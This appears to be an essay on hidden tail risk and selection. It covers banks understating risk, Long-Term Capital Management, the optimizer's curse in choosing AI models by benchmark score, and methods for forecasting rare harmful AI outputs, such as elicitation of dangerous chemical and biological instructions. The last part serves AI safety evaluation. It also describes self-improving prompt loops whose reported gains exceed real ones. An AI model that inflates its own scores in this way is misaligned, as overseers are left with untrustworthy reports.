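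The reform also helped the banks that adopted it increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the old rules. The study shows that these banks understated ordinary defaults, which isn't the same as hiding a rare disaster. But a bank that understates ordinary losses also has less capital left for a disaster.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked at banks' trading. Banks report a figure called value-at-risk, here the daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its figure about 0.6 times a quarter. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) gives the actual averages:

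| Period | Times exceeded per bank each quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.08 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.64 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.18 |

A regulator who checked these figures in 2006 would have thought banks were overstating their risk. The figures understated it during the crisis, when capital mattered most.

The averages alone don't show that banks had a motive to understate risk, because the crisis was a surprise. But Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng also found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure more often in the next quarter. In their first draft (2014), they estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital tripled the number of times this happened.

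Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that among banks that shared large loans, those with less capital reported lower risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that banks with less capital also chose less conservative methods for measuring their trading risk. Banks short of capital gain most from a low estimate and are least able to absorb the loss if it is wrong.

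### The dispute over a plain leverage limit

One response is to stop measuring risk and require the same capital for every asset. Under such a leverage limit, a bank can't reduce its requirement by reporting lower risk or buying assets with favorable ratings. Under the first Basel accord, the debt of every government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a risk weight of zero. Acharya and colleagues note that when some European governments got into trouble in 2009 and 2010, leverage ratios reflected the danger to banks that held their debt, but risk-weighted ratios didn't. They also cite research in which leverage ratios were better than risk-weighted ratios at predicting how bank shares would do in the 2007–2010 crisis.

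But a plain leverage limit strongly favors the riskiest assets. Suppose every $100 of assets needs $5 of capital. Government bonds with a margin of 20 cents per $100 earn 4% on that capital, and risky loans with a margin of $2 earn 40%. A bank that wants a higher return will sell the bonds and make the loans. Critics of the first Basel accord made the same complaint about its broad risk categories, and a leverage limit has only one category. Behn and colleagues accept that risk-based rules would be better if regulators could enforce them perfectly, but they think simpler rules with less discretion may work better in practice.

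Using both rules offsets some of the weaknesses of each. Suppose a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets or 3% of its total assets, whichever is more. If it holds only securities with a 20% weight, it needs $3 of capital per $100 of assets instead of $1.60, so it gains less from buying assets with ratings that understate their risk. If it holds only ordinary loans with a 100% weight, it still needs $8.

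Even with both requirements, a bank with an average risk weight of 20% can replace safe assets with riskier ones without needing more capital until its average reaches 37.5% (3 divided by 8), where the two requirements are equal. Neither requirement removes the incentive to choose the highest-yielding asset within a given risk weight. Some regulators may want to look at profits as well, since Meiselman and colleagues found that a bank's return on equity before a crisis predicted its tail risk better than its risk-weighted assets did.

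### The rules in 2026

The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, has moved toward combining risk-based requirements with simpler limits. After the crisis it added a leverage limit, and in 2017 it agreed on an output floor, which restricts how much banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. When the floor fully applies, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. If the standard figure is $100 and the bank's models give $50, the bank has to use $72.50. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs $5.80 of capital instead of $4. The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

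The floor prevents extreme capital savings but would miss many smaller ones. In the German study, the average risk weight for loans under the banks' own models was 49.0%, about 80% of the 61.6% average for their loans under the standard rules. If the two groups of loans were otherwise alike, the average bank would have stayed above even the full floor.

American regulators have relaxed the leverage limit for the largest banks, effective April 2026. They argued that the old limit discouraged banks from holding and trading safe assets such as Treasury bonds. This is a real drawback of a rule that ignores risk, but relaxing the limit also makes the remaining safeguards depend more on risk weights.

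Much of the current concern about insurers involves private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors. Insurers can use these ratings to set their capital requirements, and American insurance regulators have agreed on a procedure for challenging ones that look too generous. Becker and Ivashina could detect the search for yield because they had public ratings and market prices for the same bonds. Outsiders often have neither for privately rated loans, many of which rarely trade.

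## Long-Term Capital Management and bank leverage tested against the argument

Hedge funds had no capital rules in the 1990s, so only their lenders could limit how much they borrowed. Lenders did little to restrain Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), whose near-collapse in 1998 is probably the best-known example of hidden tail risk. LTCM's history fits some of the four premises well and others badly. The evidence on banks covers hundreds of institutions and several crises, but leaves more doubt about why the banks took the risk.

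### The trades and losses of Long-Term Capital Management

Well-known traders and financial economists founded LTCM in early 1994. Many of its trades were bets that two similar prices would move closer together. Suppose one government bond costs $100, and a nearly identical one that is harder to sell quickly costs $99.50. The fund buys the cheaper bond and shorts the other. If the prices meet, it gains 50 cents, which is 12.5% if it put up $4 of its own money. But if investors panic and the gap widens to $2.50, the fund loses $2, or half its money, even if the prices are sure to meet eventually.

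According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. By August 1998 it had more than 60,000 trades on its books and over $125 billion in assets, nearly four times as much as the next largest hedge fund. About 80% of its balance sheet was in the government bonds of seven rich countries, which are among the safest assets. But it had more than $25 of assets for every dollar of capital it had held in January, while most hedge funds that reported to regulators had less than $2 of assets per dollar of capital.

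On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on part of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky and hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest ones, so the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow all widened together. The fund had spread its money across many countries and markets, but it had made much the same bet in all of them. It lost $1.8 billion in August, about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of its capital.

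In September LTCM's lenders demanded more collateral, and its positions were too large to sell quickly. At talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms agreed on September 23 to put in about $3.6 billion of their own money in return for 90% of the fund.

### Who could see the risk

As the argument predicts, LTCM's record before 1998 did not include the kind of large loss that followed. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) notes that the fund had almost never had a losing month until the end of spring 1998.

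The Working Group thought the fund's investors and lenders were almost certainly not aware enough of its risks. LTCM borrowed against its securities from about 75 firms and traded derivatives with about 50, and each saw only its own part of the business. The accounts LTCM sent them contained little information about where its risks were concentrated. The firms accepted this because of the partners' reputation, the fund's record and the profits they hoped to make from dealing with it.

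The partners knew every position, but they too underestimated the risk. LTCM maintained that the fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500, and that its returns were essentially unrelated to the index. Some of its creditors' models may have given similar answers. The head of the fund later called the crisis a ten-sigma event, which is one ten standard deviations from the average. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would probably not have happened once since the universe began, so the bell curve was the wrong model.

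The idea that clients' money chases a good record fits LTCM less well. The fund started with a lot of capital, and at the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, cutting its capital by 36%, to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions about the same size, which raised its leverage by more than half.

The fund could do this because banks and securities firms, competing for hedge funds' business, had loosened their credit terms. They often asked for no collateral against losses that a trade might later cause them. Congress's auditors concluded in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that weak credit controls at banks and brokers had allowed the fund to become too large and too leveraged. So selection by past performance did help LTCM grow riskier, but in 1997 it did so through credit from lenders, while the fund was returning money to its clients.

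### What the partners lost

The third premise is that the loss comes too late or falls on others. At LTCM, the partners and original investors were left with 10% of the fund, worth about $400 million at the price the creditors paid. Their capital had been worth $4.8 billion in January. The partners also lost control of the fund.

LTCM's partners were therefore very different from Oz, the manager Foster and Young invented, who knows that a crash is likely and lives on his fees. The partners did have an incentive to borrow, since more leverage meant higher returns and fees on each dollar of capital. But if they had understood how likely the loss was, they would hardly have kept so much of their own money in the fund.

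Other people also carried some of the risk. LTCM estimated that a default would have cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion in total. The Working Group thought a rush to sell LTCM's positions could also have hurt firms that had never dealt with the fund. At a U.S. House hearing on the report, the committee's chairman said saving the fund had taken an "extraordinary intervention".

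LTCM's record is poor once the loss is counted. A dollar invested at the start of 1995 would have grown to about $2.30 by the end of 1997, then shrunk to about 20 cents after the rescue. An investor who received an average share of the 1997 payout would have ended with slightly less than her original dollar. By Chan and colleagues' figures, a dollar in the S&P 500 would have grown to about $2.20 by September 1998. LTCM had far too much leverage to survive a bad month, though one fund's history isn't enough to judge how such trades do on average.

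### Why high bank profits can be a warning

A bank's return on equity is its profit divided by its owners' capital. Meiselman and colleagues argue that in a competitive market a high return on equity, which shareholders usually welcome, is also a sign of tail risk.

Let R_F be the safe return, R_u a bank's return in good times and R_d its return in a crisis. Let π be the probability of a crisis, adjusted upward because a dollar is worth more in a crisis than in good times. If there are no bargains, the weighted average return of every bank must equal the safe return:

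(1 − π) × R_u + π × R_d = R_F

Rearranging this gives

R_d − R_F = −((1 − π)/π) × (R_u − R_F)

If π is 3%, each extra point of return in good times comes with about 32 extra points of loss in a crisis. The example pair is close to this ratio, because the tail seller earns 3 points more than the cautious strategy in ordinary years and 94 points less in a bad one.

A bank can raise its return on equity by buying riskier assets or by borrowing more, and both increase its losses in a crisis. Return on equity still reflects the risk of assets moved off the balance sheet, because their profits flow back to the bank. But a high return doesn't indicate risk if the bank earns it safely, for example because it has few competitors. Meiselman and colleagues therefore left out banks that relied heavily on credit cards or on managing trusts, though their main results were similar with those banks included.

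They tested the idea on three American crises: the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, when many lenders that specialized in home loans failed; the mortgage crisis that began in 2007; and the banking crisis of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Before the 2023 crisis, banks had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low because these paid more than short-term ones. The bonds lost value when rates rose from March 2022. Official stress tests had covered a fall in interest rates but not a rise.

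For each crisis, they compared each bank's return on equity from a year or more earlier with the average return on its shares on "bad days" during the crisis. Bad days were the worst 5% of days for an index of bank shares between 1926 and 2014. They used accounting profits for the good years because share prices then mostly move with news about the future. They used share prices for the crisis because accounts record losses slowly.

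| Crisis | Year of profits | Banks | Change in bad-day return for a one-standard-deviation higher return on equity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and loan, 1988–1990 | 1986 | 144 | −0.36 standard deviations | 13% |
| Mortgage, 2007–2010 | 2006 | 407 | −0.53 standard deviations | 28% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March–April 2023 | 2021 | 285 | −0.18 standard deviations | 3% |

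The figure was −0.30 across all three crises, and it was also negative in the 1998 crisis and among European banks between 2008 and 2012. The mortgage crisis had 170 bad days, and the average bank lost 1.9% on the average one. A bank whose return on equity had been 10 points higher in 2006 lost almost one percentage point more.

The 2023 crisis is the cleanest test, because Meiselman and colleagues added it after finishing their first draft, but it also gave the weakest result. It had only seven bad days, so chance events at individual banks affected the averages more. Return on equity also added nothing to the prediction once they controlled for each bank's beta, which measures how strongly its shares had moved with the market before the crisis. Deposits above the insured limit were a much better guide to which banks would suffer, but they had hardly mattered in the earlier crises, so regulators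 couldn't have known beforehand how much they would matter in 2023.

Risk-weighted assets were an even worse guide to how banks did on bad days. In the mortgage and 2023 crises, the only ones with data, banks with riskier assets by the official measure did slightly better on bad days than others with the same return on equity. Adding the official measure raised the share of variation explained only from 23.6% to 24.1%. But return on equity isn't a precise guide either. When Meiselman and colleagues also included size, growth and several other bank features, the effect of return on equity fell to less than 0.1, and larger banks did much worse than smaller ones.

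These results support the first premise, since someone who picked banks by their 2006 profits would, on average, have picked the ones most exposed to the crisis. The results don't support the fourth premise, that the risky strategy is worse than its rivals once the loss is counted. In Meiselman and colleagues' basic model, the higher profits exactly compensate for the crisis losses.

### Banks that did badly twice

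If a large loss undoes selection, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have become more careful or lost business to others. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this on 347 American banks and other lenders that were still operating at the end of 2006. The banks' shares fell by 26% on average from August 1998 to their lowest point that year. For every extra percentage point that a bank's shares fell then, they fell an extra 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008.

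Banks that lost more in 1998 were also more likely to fail later. Of the 347 banks, 26 (7.5%) had failed by the end of 2009. Banks with a 1998 loss one standard deviation (12.5 points) larger were 5 percentage points more likely to fail.

A general tendency for weak banks to stay weak doesn't explain the pattern. Returns in 1997, a calm year, did not predict losses in the later crisis, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in 2005 and 2006. The repeated losses came mainly from the fifth of banks hit hardest in 1998.

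Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the 51 banks in the bottom third in both crises had grown their assets 70% faster than other banks in the three years before the mortgage crisis. They also had about 30% more leverage, and short-term borrowing made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other banks. The differences were similar before 1998.

On average, the banks hurt most in 1998 still had higher leverage in 2006, even though some bankers said they had learned from the first crisis. In March 2008, Lehman Brothers' chief executive, who had also held the job in 1998, said, "We learned a ton in '98." Lehman failed six months later. A senior executive at Credit Suisse, which did relatively well in the second crisis, also credited the lessons of 1998.

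Fahlenbrach and colleagues allow that some of these banks may have tried to be careful after 1998, buying assets that seemed safer but then did unexpectedly badly. But that doesn't explain why the same banks again borrowed more and relied more on short-term loans. The study also leaves out banks that disappeared before the end of 2006, so we can't tell from it how often a loss in 1998 removed a risky bank.

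### Recklessness, guarantees or shared error

There are at least three ways to explain why so many banks were exposed. Investors and lenders may have favored banks that took hidden risks, whether or not the bankers knew about them. Bank owners may have gambled on purpose because they expected the government to bear part of the losses in a disaster. Or almost everyone may have misjudged the risk.

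Government guarantees can shift a risky bank's losses and also make its record look better. Suppose a bank has $5 of its owners' money and $95 of debt, and each year there is a 3% chance that its assets lose 20% of their value. If that happened without a guarantee, the owners would lose $5 and the lenders $15. Lenders who expected to bear that loss would charge about 45 cents a year for it. If they expect the government to repay them, they won't charge for it, which adds 9 percentage points to the bank's return on equity.

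Owners who count on such help have a reason to take profits out in good times, because money left in the bank would absorb losses that the government might otherwise cover. Meiselman and colleagues found some evidence of this. Banks that paid out one standard deviation more to shareholders in 2006 did 0.41 standard deviations worse on the bad days of the mortgage crisis. Payouts did not predict losses in 2023, perhaps because the Federal Reserve had restricted them until the middle of 2021. However, profitable banks tend to pay out more, so high payouts before 2007 may just reflect high profits.

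Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked for the effect of guarantees by comparing banks of different sizes. Losses in 1998 predicted losses in the mortgage crisis only among the larger half of their sample. This is weak evidence that big banks expected a rescue, because the larger half included every bank with more than $2 billion in assets, and a $2 billion bank is not too big to fail. The link was no stronger among banks with more than $50 billion, which could most reasonably expect help. LTCM had no government guarantee, though some of its lenders were large banks.

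The best evidence for shared error is that bank executives lost so much of their own money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held $35.6 million in their bank's shares and options, and median pay was $2.5 million a year. By the end of 2008, the executives had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported trades that would have protected an executive against a fall in the share price.

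Executives who saw the crisis coming would have sold their shares, but the losses of those who kept them don't prove that they thought their banks were safe. An executive with a large shareholding might have knowingly accepted a small chance of disaster because the guarantee made the gamble profitable for shareholders, including himself.

Some executives had also taken out a lot of money before the crash. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, in *The Wages of Failure* (2010), estimate that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Paid to Fail* (2010), they sold more shares before the collapse than they held when it came. The sales left the executives well ahead over the whole period, as the third premise would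 suggest, while shareholders who had held on lost nearly everything. Regular sales over many years don't show that the executives expected a crash.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's other main result fits selection better than it fits the idea that executives cheated their shareholders. Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake in the share price had lower share returns in the crisis, by 9.6 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation larger stake. Cash bonuses and incentives from stock options made no clear difference after accounting for other features of the banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these executives took risks they believed the market would welcome. But the result depends on measuring the stake in dollars, since the percentage of the bank that the executive owned had no significant link with its share returns.

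Scharfstein (2026), in *Bank Risk Taking and Real Economy*, gives more direct evidence of stock market pressure. During the American housing boom, publicly traded banks expanded their mortgage lending and relaxed their standards much more than privately held banks did. Scharfstein traces the difference to large institutional shareholders and pay in shares, which led the public banks to focus more on their short-term share price. Deposit insurance would not easily explain the difference, because it covers both kinds of bank.

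The repeated losses also suggest that investors and lenders were favoring particular kinds of bank rather than particular people. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found the same link between banks' losses in the two crises whether or not a bank still had its 1998 chief executive. If a few reckless individuals had caused the losses, replacing them should have weakened the link.

Shared error probably explains why so few executives sold their shares and why LTCM's partners kept their money in the fund, but not why the worst-hit banks had grown so much faster than others before both crises. Selection could explain that growth if good results attracted the money that funded it. But these banks may have grown fast because they lent carelessly, and neither the study of repeated losses nor the study of bank profits traced where the money came from.

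## Why the best-scoring AI model is usually worse than its score

Companies and researchers often choose an AI model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Like a fund's record, the score comes from a limited sample, and a model that was lucky on that sample looks better than it is. This problem occurs even among models with no rare, disastrous failures, and it has remedies that don't work against hidden tail risk.

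### Sixteen equally good models

Suppose a company tests 16 models on 100 tasks each, and every model would get 80% right in the long run. The typical random error in each score, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average about 1.77 standard errors too high, or 7 points. The winner will therefore score about 87% on the test but get 80% right when the company puts it to work.

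Each model's score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The winning score is too high because the company picked it for being high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require the options to be equally good. Let V be a model's score and v its true accuracy. Call the highest-scoring model w and the truly best model b. Then

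V_w − v_w ≥ V_w − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

The first step holds because b's true accuracy is at least as high as w's, and the second because w has the highest score. The last term is the error in b's score, which averages zero. The winner's average error therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whenever luck can change which model wins.

Testing more models increases the overstatement, but slowly. It averages 0.56 standard errors with two equally accurate models, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the models make it smaller. If three models have true accuracies of 76%, 80% and 84%, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, or about 2 points (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*). The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. The company would pick the truly best of the three models 73% of the time.

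The overstatement also shrinks if all the models take the same test, because an easy set of tasks then raises every score without helping any one model win. If the errors in the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for 16 equally good models falls from 7 points to 5.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 benchmarks. They drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% in early 2026 was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

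Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest estimates came from tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove it, because it comes from chance, not from developers tuning their models to the test.

The top-scoring candidate can look like an improvement even when nothing has improved. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts (written instructions for a model) for spotting toxic comments. They judged each prompt by its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points, but the best of 36 would gain an average of 2.7 points by chance alone.

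### Shrinking the scores

A company can correct for the curse by moving each score toward the average of all the scores:

corrected score = average + h × (score − average), where h = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies, and e is the standard error of a score. If the models are all equally good, h is zero and every corrected score equals the average. If they differ a lot and the test is long, h is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the scores. The formula is Bayes' rule when both the true accuracies and the errors follow bell curves.

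Suppose the true accuracies of the 16 models vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the standard error is again 4 points. Then h = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. The best score will be about 89%, and the corrected figure is 80 + 0.36 × 9, or about 83%.

This correction doesn't change the ranking if every model took a test of the same length. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make a similar point about corrections for the winner's curse in general, which fix the estimate but can't find a more effective choice. The ranking can change if the tests differ in length. With the same spread of true accuracies, a score of 90% on 20 tasks shrinks to 81%, while 87% on 400 tasks shrinks only to 85%.

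Knowing s is hard because nobody sees the true accuracies. The company can estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the scores, but with only 16 models the estimate is imprecise. If it assumes a spread of 6 points when the true spread is 3, it will correct the 89% only to 86%. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to such assumptions, arguably more so after selection.

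Testing the winner again on new tasks avoids the assumption. The tasks used to choose a model are the selection set, and separate tasks used only to check that choice are the held-out set. On 100 held-out tasks, the winner among 16 equal models would score 80% on average, though any single result would have a standard error of 4 points. The company also has to avoid using the held-out set to choose. If it drops the winner for a poor held-out score and tries the runner-up on the same tasks, those tasks become part of the selection set.

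Holding tasks back for scoring leaves fewer for choosing among candidates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reduce this problem by splitting the same tasks many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each candidate prompt gets, and the other supplies the scores. They average the results over all the splits. In their experiments, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

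### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems repeatedly use the same tasks to choose between candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that try to improve their own instructions. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The system scored these on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang ran 20 rounds with the same selection set, and used 600 held-out items to estimate how good the instructions really were.

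The main experiment used small Qwen models to classify questions, sort bank customers' messages, and solve grade-school math problems. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The loops did find real improvements in classifying questions, and the larger selection set helped. The smallest model gained 24 points with 256 items and 14 with 16.

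Hu and Tang also ran loops in which they scored every proposed instruction on held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and a few were catastrophic.

An instruction that ruins a model's accuracy usually does badly even on a short test, so these catastrophes were not hidden tail risks. But the few terrible rewrites increased the spread of true effects, so the shrinkage formula overstated how reliable the small differences among the better candidates were.

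Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting changes, and none reliably beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better. One accepted a new instruction only if it passed a standard significance test. Another chose the best candidate on half the selection items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. A third used shrinkage, with assumptions taken from earlier runs. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points behind the simple rule on average and the two-halves rule 1.6 points behind, though chance could explain both differences. The significance test lost 7 points of real improvement on the question task with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one.

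With so few items, a strict rule rejects many real improvements along with the lucky ones. Hu and Tang suggest that the simple rule may also become stricter by itself, because once a lucky instruction is adopted, later ones have to beat its inflated score on the same items. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Hu and Tang found the same problem outside their own loop. GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, also keeps the candidate with the best score on a reused set. They started it from the best program it had already found and gave it 16 items. Its scores rose by 25 points on both tasks they tried, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

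A small held-out check at the end did work. Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 new items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items used to choose among candidates. The check removed the average bias in the loop's reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the true gain in those runs averaged only 6.2 points, so measuring gains of a few points takes several hundred held-out items.

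### When separate data are not enough

Held-out testing works here because a tester can run the chosen instruction on new items and see the results. In many other decisions, nobody can observe the results of the options not taken. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives the example of agencies that place refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. The records show whether each refugee found a job in the city where the agency sent her, but not whether she would have found one elsewhere. Analysts train a statistical model to predict the missing outcomes and use it to choose new placements. Many then use the same model, or a similar one, to estimate how much the new placements would help.

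Bastani and colleagues simulated placing people in 43 locations, where no placement could change total employment. The usual method still reported gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugees, made with the same method, range from 22 to 75%. Those gains could still be real, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that avoid the problem. But of the 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in a leading management journal, 53 relied on a model to fill in the results.

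Evaluating the choice on separate data may not help, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.95, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through zero to a very large sample of doses. The line is close to the truth almost everywhere, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 97.5 at a dose of 1. He recommends that dose, which does nothing. A colleague who fits a straight line to a second sample gets the same line and confirms the recommendation. New data reduce errors due to chance, but they don't correct an error that both analysts build into their models.

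More flexible models can have a similar problem. Their builders shrink the estimates toward zero where data are scarce, to avoid overreacting to noise. The resulting errors can be much the same in every sample, and a search for the best decision will favor options that these errors make look better than they are. Bastani and colleagues accept that separate data are enough when the estimates are unbiased, like a model's score on a random sample of real tasks. For the refugees, an analyst can get an unbiased estimate by counting only those who happened to go where the new plan would have sent them, and giving more weight to the less likely placements. With 43 locations, that leaves few people to count, so the estimate is very noisy.

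A predictor can also be wrong because its training data contained no failures. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), AI agents and other search programs design aircraft wings. A detailed simulation takes about 30 processor-hours, so most of the programs first screen designs with a learned model that takes about a second. Its developers trained it only on successful simulations, and it often gave high scores to designs whose simulations then failed. More data of the same kind would not have helped it predict those failures. Of 6,629 requests for a detailed simulation, 4,009 produced no valid result, though a failed simulation doesn't mean that the wing itself would fail.

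### A rare failure is a different problem

Suppose a company compares two models on 1,000 tasks each. Model A gets 82% right in the long run, but it fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, for example by deleting a customer's records. Model B gets 80% right and never fails disastrously.

A outscores the other model by 2 points on average, with a standard error of 1.75 points, so A scores higher about 87% of the time. A's disastrous failure has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999^1000) of appearing in the test.

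Shrinkage doesn't help the company. If the scores come out at 82% and 80%, the formula moves both toward 81% and leaves A ahead. A's score has no error to correct, because A really does get 82% right. Even if the disaster happened during the test, counting it as one more wrong answer would lower A's score by only a tenth of a point.

A held-out set of another 1,000 tasks also has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Longer tests reduce the optimizer's curse, but here they also make the company more likely to choose A, and they are unlikely to reveal the danger until they are much longer still.

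| Tasks per model | Chance that A scores higher | Chance that A's disaster appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The rule of three shows that 1,000 tasks without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 0.3%, which is 300 times A's true rate. The same limit applies to B, so the rule gives a company no reason to prefer either model.

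A is still the better choice if a disaster does less harm than 2,000 ordinary mistakes, because it gets about 2,000 more tasks right than B for every disaster. Losing customer records could easily do more harm than that, but the company can't make the comparison if it doesn't know the risk exists.

The test favors A because of its extra 2 points of accuracy. If models with disastrous failures scored no higher than others, choosing by score would pick them no more often than random choice would. Selection favors hidden tail risk only when whatever causes the rare failure also raises the ordinary score. For someone who sells crash insurance, the same contracts earn premiums in ordinary times and cause the losses in a crash.

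The two problems also look different after the company chooses a model. If the winner was merely lucky, the company will probably notice within a few hundred tasks that it is less accurate than its score. If the winner was A, the company will see accuracy of about 82%, matching its test score, and will complete an average of 100,000 tasks before the first disaster.

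## Estimating AI failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, as model A's does, will almost never appear in a test of 1,000. A developer who could estimate that risk in advance could weigh it against the model's higher score. Since 2025, researchers have published several methods that try to estimate such risks from a few hundred or a few thousand tests.

Safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in every billion queries. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million test queries without a failure.

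Safety training doesn't close this gap. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that such training often makes bad answers improbable instead of impossible, which moves them into the tail.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 safe answers and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behavior the query's elicitation probability. They can measure it even for a query that has never produced a harmful answer, for example by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful sentence.

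Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows:

1. They draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
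4. They extend the line to rarer queries, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

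They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's language model Claude. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Some missed by far more, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

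The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the trend would hold for billions of queries, but checking that would require running billions.

The line can also miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 100,000 has an unusual feature that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query. If it doesn't include one, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 is still 2%. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100,000 has the feature and is therefore certain to fail.

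### Sampling from an unsafe model

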